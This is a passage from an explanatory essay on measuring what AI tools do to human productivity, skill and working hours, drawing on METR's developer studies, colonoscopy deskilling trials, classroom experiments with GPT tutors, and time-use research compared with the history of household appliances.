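However, InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes another survey, by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved during that year. Developers may have had to spend more time correcting AI's output, or Atlassian may have surveyed different people. The drop could also be due to reference drift, where developers get used to a job taking two hours and stop counting the extra hours it used to take. The reported percentages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

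### Other ways to measure the gain

According to *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, nobody is likely to repeat the original measurement, because AI tools are now so widespread. METR has proposed six alternatives, each with a weakness.

| Design | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | They cost more as unaided work becomes more burdensome |
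| Records of everyday work | People choose when to use AI, so tasks done with it differ from tasks done without it |
| Questionnaires | People misjudge how they would have done without AI |
| A fixed task for everyone | The task may not resemble real work |
| Tests of what AI agents can do alone | They do not measure how much people gain |
| Each person uses AI for all tasks or for none | More people refuse to join, and the estimate is less precise |

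METR has since run a pilot with a fixed task and an older AI model, rather than no AI, as the baseline. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes how participants got either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, at random, and spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

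Nobody has to give up AI in a trial like this, so the most enthusiastic users have less reason to avoid it. The older model can also serve as a fixed baseline for as long as its maker keeps it available. But the trial measures only how much better one model is than another, not how much either improves on working without AI. Researchers could in principle multiply such comparisons together, model by model, back to a time when people still agreed to work without AI. Any errors would multiply too, and researchers would still need an initial comparison of work with and without AI, like METR's early-2025 experiment.

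Researchers can use company records to study gains without asking anyone to stop using AI, but they have to make assumptions to turn those records into a productivity figure. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argued from this that coding agents more than double what individual researchers there achieve. In the simplest version of the model that METR (2026) used, the overall gain is the coding gain raised to the power of coding's share of the working day before AI. An eightfold coding gain therefore means an overall gain of 2.8 times if that share was a half and 1.5 times if it was a fifth. More code also does not always mean more work done. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, but took longer.

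*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses differences in when firms adopted AI to compare changes across 718 firms. It finds that AI tools raised coding productivity, but that firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, human code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. This method requires firms that have not yet adopted AI, and these are becoming scarce.

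The problem also occurs outside programming. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance, in fields from biosecurity to education. The experts described shifting baselines as a recurring difficulty. One remedy they proposed was a phased rollout, in which an organisation gives some people a tool earlier than others and researchers compare the two groups in the meantime. People may mind waiting for a tool less than giving one up, though again a phased rollout works only where AI is not yet in use.

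METR has also tried using a company's own past as the baseline, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how fast the company's models are improving. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks is about twice what it was, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The assessment is good evidence that AI now makes some technical work much faster, which supports METR's view that its second experiment understated the gains.

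### Faster work and better lives

A programmer can be slower with AI and still be better off. Some developers in the first experiment said that AI made the work take less effort, and many went on using Cursor. The average task took about two hours, so a 19% slowdown added about 23 minutes. A programmer might accept that delay to finish less tired, or she might have stopped using AI at once if she had known about it. Becker and colleagues list "trading speed for ease" among the possible causes of the slowdown but could not establish how much it mattered.

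Even if AI makes a programmer faster, her own life may change little if her employer gains most of the extra value. METR asked workers in a survey what AI was worth to them personally, and the median respondent claimed to be willing to give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence. It used an AI model to estimate the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. METR suggests that a better version of the survey would take AI away from some respondents for a month.

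The developers who refused turned down real money, so their choice is good evidence that they would have disliked going back to working without AI on half their tasks. It does not show how much they had gained since they last worked that way, because people who have grown used to AI may refuse for the same reasons that they ask for more money to give it up. The developer who compared coding without AI to crossing a city on foot presumably once did all their coding that way, and may not have minded it.

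## Colonoscopists and pupils whose unaided skill may change

METR's programmers could refuse to work without AI, so nobody knows how well those who refused would have done without it. Doctors who look for growths in the bowel give a clearer view of unaided skill, because some clinics use AI for some patients and not others and count how many growths the doctors find.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the wall while slowly pulling the camera out. She is looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and she can usually remove them on the spot. The standard measure of how well she does this is the *adenoma detection rate*, or ADR:

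ADR = colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma ÷ all her colonoscopies

Patients of doctors with a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Computer-aided detection* is AI software that analyses the camera's live pictures and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the ADR was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it.

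### Two baselines in four Polish clinics

Late in 2021, four Polish centres installed such a system and began a trial in which the AI processor switched itself on or off according to the date. The doctors therefore could not avoid working unaided in the way some programmers had. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before the AI arrived with roughly three months afterwards, leaving out each centre's first hundred colonoscopies after installation. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

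| Procedures | Patients with an adenoma found | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than a few months earlier (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues concluded that regular exposure to AI might have caused *deskilling*, a loss of ability in people who rely on a machine.

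The table gives two answers to the question of how much the AI helped:

against the new unaided rate: 186/734 − 145/648 = +3.0 points

against the old unaided rate: 186/734 − 226/795 = −3.1 points

An ordinary trial would report the +3.0, since it would compare the same doctors over the same months. That figure estimates what a patient gained in early 2022 if her appointment fell on a day when the AI was on. The −3.1 comes from comparing her with a patient from the previous autumn, before the clinic had any AI. By that baseline, even the patients who got AI did worse. Replacing it with the later baseline makes a loss look like a gain, which is comparison drift.

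A standard calculation gives an interval of about −1.5 to +7.5 for the gain and −7.5 to +1.4 for the loss, so either could be zero. The six-point fall in unaided detection is more certain.

Readers of the study have confused the two baselines. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, who took the study to show that AI still finds more cancers overall. For adenomas, which the ADR mostly counts, that is true compared with the new unaided rate but false compared with the old one.

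Budzyń and colleagues think the same drift may have affected the earlier randomised trials, which treated colonoscopy without AI as ordinary care. If the doctors in those trials were also using AI on other patients, their unaided work may have been worse than ordinary care, and the 8-point gain would overstate AI's benefit. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI. Trials could avoid the problem by randomising doctors as well as patients, so that some doctors never use AI.

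### What else changed that winter

The Polish clinics did not get AI at randomly chosen times, and Budzyń and colleagues had no clinics without AI to compare them with. Other changes between the autumn and the early spring could also have lowered the rate.

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the increase might have left doctors tired or hurried, so that they found fewer adenomas. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so some of the increase replaced screening work that had stopped, and the doctors may not have been much busier.

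The suspension may have mattered more because it changed which patients came. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which strongly affect how many adenomas people have, and the odds of finding one were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced. They could not adjust for unrecorded information, such as the reason for the examination, which was missing for more than a third of patients. People who had waited a long time may have been the ones whose symptoms worried their doctors least. Zhou adds that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect what they find.

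The fall was also largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, which dropped by 12.1 points from 39.7%. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, since a centre's rate tends to fall back after a few lucky months. This explains why the best centres fell most, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall at all four.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. Osmani suspects that the doctors had changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was running. A doctor who has come to expect a box around every polyp may look less carefully when the software is off, though she could find as many polyps as ever if she tried. Patients lose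 out whether their doctor's attention or ability has declined, but attention should recover faster.

The adenomas the doctors missed were probably small, too. Advanced adenomas are the kind most likely to become cancer, and the doctors found 0.062 of them per colonoscopy before the AI arrived and 0.063 afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal from a single study with a weak design, which seems fair.

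### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp that she judged to be 5 millimetres or larger. Unlike the adenoma detection rate (ADR), this measure does not require a laboratory report.

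| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it: their odds of finding a polyp were 43% higher than before, after adjustment for differences between patients. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so Pedersen and colleagues found neither deskilling nor lasting learning.

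The inexperienced doctors' rate of 36.3% in the last phase mostly reflects which doctors did the colonoscopies, rather than a partly retained gain. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had found polyps in the same share of patients as in the first phase, the last-phase mix of doctors would still have produced a rate of 35.8%. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for the doctors and their patients, the odds of finding polyps were only 3% higher than at the start.

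Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order. The inexperienced group averaged about 17 months between the first and last phases, and doctors normally improve with that much practice. A steady rate could therefore mean that AI did no harm, or that it cancelled out the improvement they would otherwise have made. A comparison group that never had AI would have shown which was true.

The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland, but their result is less reassuring than it looks. The interval for the change in their unaided detection rate runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is barely possible. AI also never raised their detection rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the software, and people who ignore a tool are unlikely to come to depend on it.

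The two studies may not conflict. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work in weeks when the same doctors were using AI on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was gone, and they suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors have to manage alone. Their measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which a slightly less attentive doctor would be most likely to miss. The Budzyń study is more relevant to a hospital that keeps its AI but sometimes has to work without it. The Pedersen study is more useful for judging whether deskilling would last if the hospital gave AI up.

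Okumura and other researchers in Japan followed endoscopists for three years after AI arrived and found that unaided detection did not decline, though the doctors had three more years of practice by the end. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate, when they were not using AI. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study did not randomly assign patients, so a trial would be needed to show whether AI caused the difference.

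### Learning with AI from the start

An experienced doctor's past performance can serve as a baseline for judging whether she has lost a skill. Someone who learns with AI from the beginning has no such baseline, so researchers have to compare her with people who learned without AI to judge whether she ever acquires the skill.

Bastani et al. (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied high-school pupils in Turkey who were practising mathematics. One group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints without giving the answer away, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. The rest practised without AI. All the pupils then sat an exam without any help.

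| Compared with pupils who never had AI | Practice score | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | no significant difference |

Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" and so learned less from each problem. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. But GPT Tutor did not raise exam scores, though it more than doubled practice scores, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated both tools. The experiment avoids the main weakness of the Polish study because the control group never had AI, and their exam results show what the other pupils would probably have achieved without it. The experiment covered only GPT-4 and one part of the school year, and the exam came soon after the practice, so the results don't show whether the pupils caught up later.

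Trainee endoscopists may have gained from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six young Polish doctors, half of whom had trained with AI. Over each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group had an ADR of 35.5% and the others 30.3%. Orzeszko and colleagues think the constant alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though that figure was missing for 38% of patients.

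With 6,000 patients, the difference of about 5 points is statistically very clear, but the study in effect compares two groups of three doctors who were not randomly assigned. Orzeszko and colleagues mention that ADRs among trainees elsewhere range from 14% to 36%. Given that spread, one unusually good trainee in the AI group could have produced the whole gap.

If both results are right, they may differ because of what the AI left people to do. GPT Base could do the pupil's whole exercise. The endoscopy software marks a suspicious spot, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, look at the spot and decide, which gives her practice with immediate feedback. In this respect the software is more like GPT Tutor, which gave hints.

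### How better help can lower skill and welfare

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, set out a mathematical model of how this can go wrong in the long run. In its simplest form, a person's total input to a task is the sum of her effort e, her skill s and the AI's help a:

x = e + s + a

Output p(x) rises with input, but each further unit adds less. Effort has a cost of γ (gamma) per unit, so she chooses the effort that maximises

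p(x) − γe

She works until the burden of another unit of effort would outweigh what it adds, which happens when her input reaches some level x*. Her effort is therefore x* − s − a, or zero if skill and AI already bring her to x*. Better AI reduces her effort one for one until it reaches zero. This does not harm a person of fixed skill, because she produces at least as much as before with less work.

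Aouad and colleagues then let skill depend on effort. People move up a level of skill at a rate λ(e), which is higher the more effort they make, and slip down a level at a constant rate μ (mu). With only two levels, novice and expert, the long-run balance is:

time as an expert ÷ time as a novice = λ(e) ÷ μ

where e is the novice's effort. Better AI lowers that effort, so people spend less of their lives as experts.

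An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a novice's skill is worth 0 units of input and an expert's is worth 30. Each unit of input adds 1 to output up to 10 units and 0.5 after that. A unit of effort is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.6 to output, so nobody makes an effort once her input has reached 10. A novice becomes an expert at a rate of 0.1 + 0.1e per year, where e is her effort, and expertise lasts a year on average.

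| AI's help | Novice's effort | Share of time as an expert | Average output | Average output minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 52% | 15.2 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 38% | 14.7 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 9% | 11.4 | 11.4 |

Moderate AI lowers output a little but leaves her better off, because she works less. Strong AI leaves her worse off than no AI, even though at any moment both a novice and an expert do better with it. An experimenter who switched the strong AI off for an afternoon would find that it was helping her, because the harm, shown in the third column, takes years to appear.

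The result holds only under three conditions. Learning must depend on effort, since the problem disappears if people acquire skill at the same pace however hard they try. Better AI must also slow learning by a larger percentage than it increases the expert's lead over the novice. In the example, raising the AI's help from 9 to 10 halves the learning rate, from 0.2 to 0.1, while the expert's lead grows only from 14.5 to 15. Finally, skills must fade fast enough. If expertise lasted twenty years instead of one, average output would be higher with the strong AI (20.0) than without AI (19.6). Aouad and colleagues therefore think the paradox is unlikely for foundational skills that people hardly forget, and more likely for new and advanced ones. They cite a randomised trial in which developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding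 and were not significantly faster. Developers who used the AI to ask conceptual questions kept their learning.

People in the basic model ignore how today's effort affects tomorrow's skill. Aouad and colleagues show that even when people plan ahead, output can still fall, and so can long-run welfare, which accounts for the burden of effort. The proofs show only what can happen, and the model's rates of learning and forgetting would have to come from data for each skill.

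The model fits the pupils and the programming trial better than the Polish endoscopists, since doctors with decades of practice should be slow to forget. Another part of the paper may describe the endoscopists better. When AI sometimes fails and people must decide how hard to work before they know whether it will, a more capable AI can reduce output even if nobody loses any skill. This happens if the returns to extra input shrink faster and faster, so that the output lost to reduced effort when the AI fails exceeds what the better AI adds when it works. For example, an endoscopist who relaxes because the software usually finds polyps is less likely to catch one that the software misses.

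### Forgetting long division

Most adults who learned long division at school could no longer do it reliably, and few of them are worse off, because calculators are cheap and nearly always available and correct. Whether a lost skill matters therefore depends partly on how often people will have to do without the tool.

For endoscopists this can be put in numbers. Let g be the gain in detection with AI over the *old* unaided rate, l the loss in unaided detection, and f the share of colonoscopies in which the AI is on. Patients as a group are better off, as measured by adenomas found, if

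f × g > (1 − f) × l

If the 8-point gain in the pooled trials were a gain over the old rate, and unaided detection fell by 6 points as in Poland, a clinic's overall detection rate would be higher than before if it used AI in more than 43% of colonoscopies. A clinic that used it for everyone would hardly need to worry about deskilling. But with the Polish figures g is −3.1, and patients would be worse off even if the clinic always used AI. Zhou's unit at Stanford stopped using a detection system after three months because it saw no significant improvement, and without a gain from AI, nothing offsets a loss of skill.

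Detection rates are also only an indirect measure of what patients care about. Many of the extra growths found with AI are tiny adenomas, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. If the extra tiny adenomas would never have harmed anyone, neither the AI's gain nor the doctors' loss matters much. If the Japanese figures on larger growths reflect a real effect, detection rates could improve while patients did worse.

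Colonoscopy also differs from long division in that losing skill or attention makes the *aided* result worse too. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to expose every fold of the bowel wall, and only she can catch what the software misses. This may be why the Polish rate with AI was below the old rate without it. Someone who has forgotten long division gets the same answer from a calculator as someone who remembers it. The doctor's loss of skill also harms the patient, who has no way of noticing it.

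School mathematics falls between the two. A pupil who will always have a chatbot may never need to solve an equation by hand, and a 17% lower exam score could one day seem as unimportant as poor handwriting. But she needs some algebra to learn later mathematics and to recognise when she has asked the chatbot the wrong question, so losing it would leave her worse off even with a chatbot.

Even when a lost skill is like long division, its absence can inflate the estimate of how much the tool has helped people, as it did for the driver who never learned the streets. A calculator saves an adult who has forgotten the method far more time on a sum than it would have saved a practised schoolchild in 1960. But it also spared the adult many hours of practice as a child, and timing the sum would not measure that gain.

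## Working hours when standards rise with the tools

A calculator makes each sum faster, but a bookkeeper's day gets shorter only if nobody asks her for more sums. People who get a faster tool may expect more of themselves, and others may expect more of them, until the extra work fills the time the tool saved. Historians described this pattern in housework decades before anyone looked for it in work with AI.

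### Washing machines and clean sheets

Between about 1920 and 1960, American households acquired washing machines, vacuum cleaners, refrigerators and gas or electric stoves. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that these conveniences mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done, and that middle-class women then struggled to meet ever higher standards of cleanliness. In "Less Work For Mother?", an article for the magazine *Invention & Technology*, she wrote that full-time housewives did fifty to sixty hours of housework a week early in the century and still did about as much around 1980.

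Laundry took an average of 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. By the 1980s, a housewife with an automatic washer and dryer washed roughly ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Teenagers had begun to change their underwear every day instead of every weekend, and housewives put two fresh sheets on a bed each week instead of one. Families that had beaten their rugs twice a year now vacuumed them every week.

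Housewives also took over work that other people used to do. Servants became scarce, and the home washing machine put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business. A housewife who gave up her machine in 1964 could have been worse off than before she bought it, because nobody was left to take in the washing. This comparison drift would have made the machine seem more valuable than it had been at first.

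Standards of housework are hard to measure because few people record how often they do chores such as changing the sheets. Cowan (1976), in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, relied partly on articles and advertisements in women's magazines. She called the rise in standards during the 1920s "a likely possibility, but not something that can be proved".

For *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey linked old time diaries, in which people recorded how they spent their day, to recent surveys. She estimated that working-age women spent about 6 fewer hours a week on home production in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Men spent 13 more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900, and the average for the whole population rose slightly.

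Ramey disagrees with Cowan about women, whose housework fell by 18 hours a week over the century in her estimates, and her figures for men are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines relieved them of housework. Part of the disagreement comes from whom they counted. Cowan's fifty to sixty hours are for women without paid jobs, and she put employed wives at about 35. The share of married women in the labour force rose from 24.8% in 1950 to 50.1% in 1980. If housewives had done 55 hours and employed wives 35 throughout, the average for married women would have fallen from 50 hours to 45 with no change in either group's hours. But Ramey's result for the whole population supports Cowan's larger point, because a century of appliances did not reduce the total time Americans put into their homes.

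### Longer days in exposed occupations

In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Jiang, Park and two other economists looked for a similar pattern in paid work. They used American Time Use Survey interviews, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute steps. Their sample covered 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and left out the technology industry. On average, these people worked 35.2 hours a week and had 55.3 hours of leisure.

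The diaries do not record whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated how exposed each occupation was to it. They picked the most cited 1% of AI patents from each year and had one of OpenAI's GPT models score, from 1 to 10, how well each patent matched the official list of each occupation's tasks. They then added up each occupation's scores over five years of patents and converted the total to a rank from 1 to 100. Managers of computer systems ranked near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers near the bottom.

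People in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure worked 2.25 hours a week more than similar people in occupations at the 25th, and had 1.55 hours less leisure. When Jiang and colleagues looked only at changes within occupations, the extra work came to 1.15 hours a week. The lost leisure was mostly time for relaxing, socialising and travelling, while screen time hardly changed.

They also compared 2022 with 2023, using another team's measure of which jobs ChatGPT could help with. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. If hours rose by 4 in exposed jobs and by 1 in the rest, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be 3 hours. For the same step from the 25th percentile to the 75th, they estimated 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure.

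That is a very large effect for a tool's first year. If the share of people using ChatGPT at work was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, each extra user would have had to add 12.5 hours a week, unless people who did not use it also worked longer. Other changes in office life, such as how many people worked from home, could explain part of the rise. The survey also interviews different people each year, so it cannot show whether any individual's day got longer. The estimate of about an hour, based on two decades of diaries, is easier to believe.

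Jiang and colleagues give three reasons why AI might lengthen the working day. First, an extra hour of work is worth more when AI makes it more productive. They found longer hours and higher hourly wages in occupations where AI mostly complements people's work. Second, AI helps employers monitor their staff. After the move to remote work in 2020, employees in the jobs most open to AI monitoring worked about 2.2 hours a week longer, again for the step between percentiles, while the self-employed, who have no employer to monitor them, did not. The third reason is workers' lack of bargaining power. Hours rose much less where employers had the most trouble keeping staff, presumably because workers there could take some of the gain as time off.

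### How a faster pace becomes the expected one

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas School of Business at Berkeley, saw expectations change at an American technology firm with about 200 employees, which they studied from April to December 2025. They observed people at work two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The firm offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. In their Harvard Business Review article *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), they report that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked.

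Product managers and designers began to write code, and engineers had to correct their code and coach them. People typed prompts over lunch, during meetings or just before leaving their desks. Many ran several AI tasks at once and kept checking on them. As employees saw how much their colleagues were now doing, that pace became normal, mostly without explicit demands from managers. The faster pace made people rely more on AI, which led them to attempt still more. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but said, "You just work the same amount or even more." Similarly, the households Cowan described began changing underwear daily without being ordered to, though soap companies encouraged it.

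Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group, so a busy year at the company without AI might have looked much the same, and their article gives no figures for hours. Employees also chose much of the extra work and often enjoyed it. A designer who spends her lunch break building something she couldn't have built before may be glad of the chance. Ranganathan and Ye expect fatigue and burnout once the novelty fades, but their eight-month study may have been too short to show this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the strain in his own work, writing that he can get a great deal done with two or three projects running in parallel, but that after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone.

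### Time saved in Korea and Denmark

Korean workers report more of the benefit people usually hope for from AI. Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 of them in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Among the 37.4% who had used generative AI for work in the previous week, working time, excluding breaks and idle time, had fallen by 3.8% on average, though about half reported little or no change. Users also rated their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so users who had saved more time did not tend to report larger increases in output.

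Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. The 3.8% of working time saved would be about an hour and a half, so on-the-job leisure probably accounts for only part of it. Users may also have gone home earlier, or their answers may not be entirely consistent. Those who saved more time reported a larger rise in satisfaction with work, even after Suh and Oh allowed for changes in output.

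These answers depend on how well people remember working without AI, and METR's programmers were wrong about that in early 2025. The Korean gain may also be temporary, because an employee can finish early and relax only until her manager notices that the work takes less time. Suh and Oh think that many employers still expect a fixed amount of work, and that output will grow once firms change jobs and incentives to encourage it.

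Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard checked such reports against official records. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, and linked the answers to administrative data on pay and hours. Users reported saving 3% of their time on average, close to the Korean figure. But they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out effects larger than 1%. Their updated paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), still finds no effect two years after the launch of ChatGPT and rules out effects above 2%, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. The result also held for intensive users and for people who reported large gains. The content of jobs did change, as employers created new tasks such as checking AI output.

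| Study | Hours measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, United States | One day's diary per person | Less exposed occupations | 1.15 to 3.75 more hours a week |
| Suh and Oh, South Korea | Users' own estimates, without breaks | Their work before AI, as they remember it | 3.8% less |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Official records | Workers and workplaces without chatbots | Under 2% either way |

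These results can all be true at once. An employee with a 37-hour contract might save an hour a week with a chatbot, spend half of it on longer coffee breaks and the rest on a new task, and then answer messages for an hour on Sunday. An official record would probably still show 37 hours. She would tell a researcher that AI saved her an hour on her usual tasks. Her time diary would show a longer week if the interviewer happened to ask about Sunday.

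The countries differ too. Danish unions are strong, so if Jiang and colleagues are right about bargaining, hours should rise less there than in the United States. The American figures also describe people in exposed occupations, whether or not they used AI, while the other two studies are about people who did. And a comparison between users and non-users can miss a rise in pace that affects both. If half an office starts answering clients within the hour, the other half may have to do the same. Humlum and Vestergaard reduce this problem by also comparing whole workplaces, but that comparison would still miss a standard that rises across an industry.

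These figures on hours all predate the AI agents of 2026. The American diaries end in 2023, the Danish results run to about the end of 2024, and the Korean survey took place in mid-2025.

### Half the time, twice the reports

Suppose a claims clerk at an insurance company writes 10 reports a week, and each takes her 4 hours. A chatbot cuts the time to 2 hours. The length of her week is then:

hours worked = reports expected × hours per report

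The time per report has halved, so her week gets shorter only if her manager expects fewer than 20 reports. The satisfaction scores in this table are invented and assume that she judges her workload against the one she was used to.

| | Before AI | With AI, 10 reports expected | With AI, 20 expected | With AI, 24 expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work in her diary | 40 | 20 | 40 | 48 |
| Reports written | 10 | 10 | 20 | 24 |
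| Satisfaction with her workload, out of 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Hours she would need without AI | 40 | 40 | 80 | 96 |

In the second column, she has gained 20 free hours. An economist who measured only output would see no change, which is why Suh and Oh think that productivity statistics may understate what AI does for workers. Once her manager expects 20 reports, her output has doubled, but her diary and satisfaction score are the same as before she had the chatbot. At 24 reports, she produces more than twice as much as she used to and has less free time.

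The last row shows what an experimenter would find by taking the chatbot away. Writing 20 reports a week takes her 80 hours by hand and 40 with the chatbot, so it seems to save her 40 hours a week. She would probably also want a large payment to give it up. Yet she has no more free time than she had before AI.

Whether anyone is better off depends on what the additional reports are worth. If policyholders now receive their money in one week instead of two, they benefit, but a survey of clerks would miss it. If the reports are sales proposals and rival firms have also doubled theirs, the extra work may largely cancel out. Jiang and colleagues found that firms became more profitable when their workforce was more exposed to AI. They think firms and customers got most of the gain, although workers' wages rose too.

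### What a minute is worth

Time is easier to compare across decades than ratings are, because an hour was the same length in 1925 and 1964, while nobody can be sure that a score of 7 out of 10 meant the same thing in both years. This let Ramey combine diaries from opposite ends of a century, though she still had to rely on people's decisions about what to count. Some early researchers counted taking children to the playground as housework, and others counted it as leisure. Today, an employee who types a prompt while eating lunch may not think of it as work, and it is too brief to show up in a diary with 15-minute intervals. Work could therefore spread through the day in the way Ranganathan and Ye describe without adding much to the recorded total.

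The other difficulty is that people do not value all hours equally. Cowan argued that washing machines had saved much more of people's energy than their time. She wrote that nobody who had washed a sheet by hand without hot running water would want to go back to it. Time spent on laundry rose 7% between 1925 and 1964, but it is hard to believe that laundry became more of a burden.

One remedy is to weight each hour by how unpleasant it is. Suppose women in 1925 rated an hour of laundry 8 out of 10 for unpleasantness, and women in 1964, judging by the same standard, would have rated theirs 3. The weekly burden falls from 5.8 hours × 8 = 46.4 to 6.2 hours × 3 = 18.6, a drop of 60%. But most women in 1964 didn't judge by the 1925 standard. If they had grown up with washing machines, they might have rated an hour of laundry 6, making the burden 37.2 and the drop only 20%. The weights change with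 people's standards, which is the problem that counting minutes was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues have a version of this problem. They calculate that workers lose about 5.5% of the value of their weekly leisure in the step from low to high AI exposure, using other researchers' estimates of what people value in life, and those estimates come from people's own reports of their well-being.

Physical effort is easier to compare across generations than unpleasantness. An early home economist strapped a device for measuring metabolism to a student's back and found that the student used more energy cleaning a carpet with a vacuum cleaner than with a stiff broom, though the vacuum cleaner worked better. Cowan noted that the heaviest part of washday was lifting and carrying wet laundry, which the early machines did not change. So the relief that now seems obvious may have come later than the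 machines.

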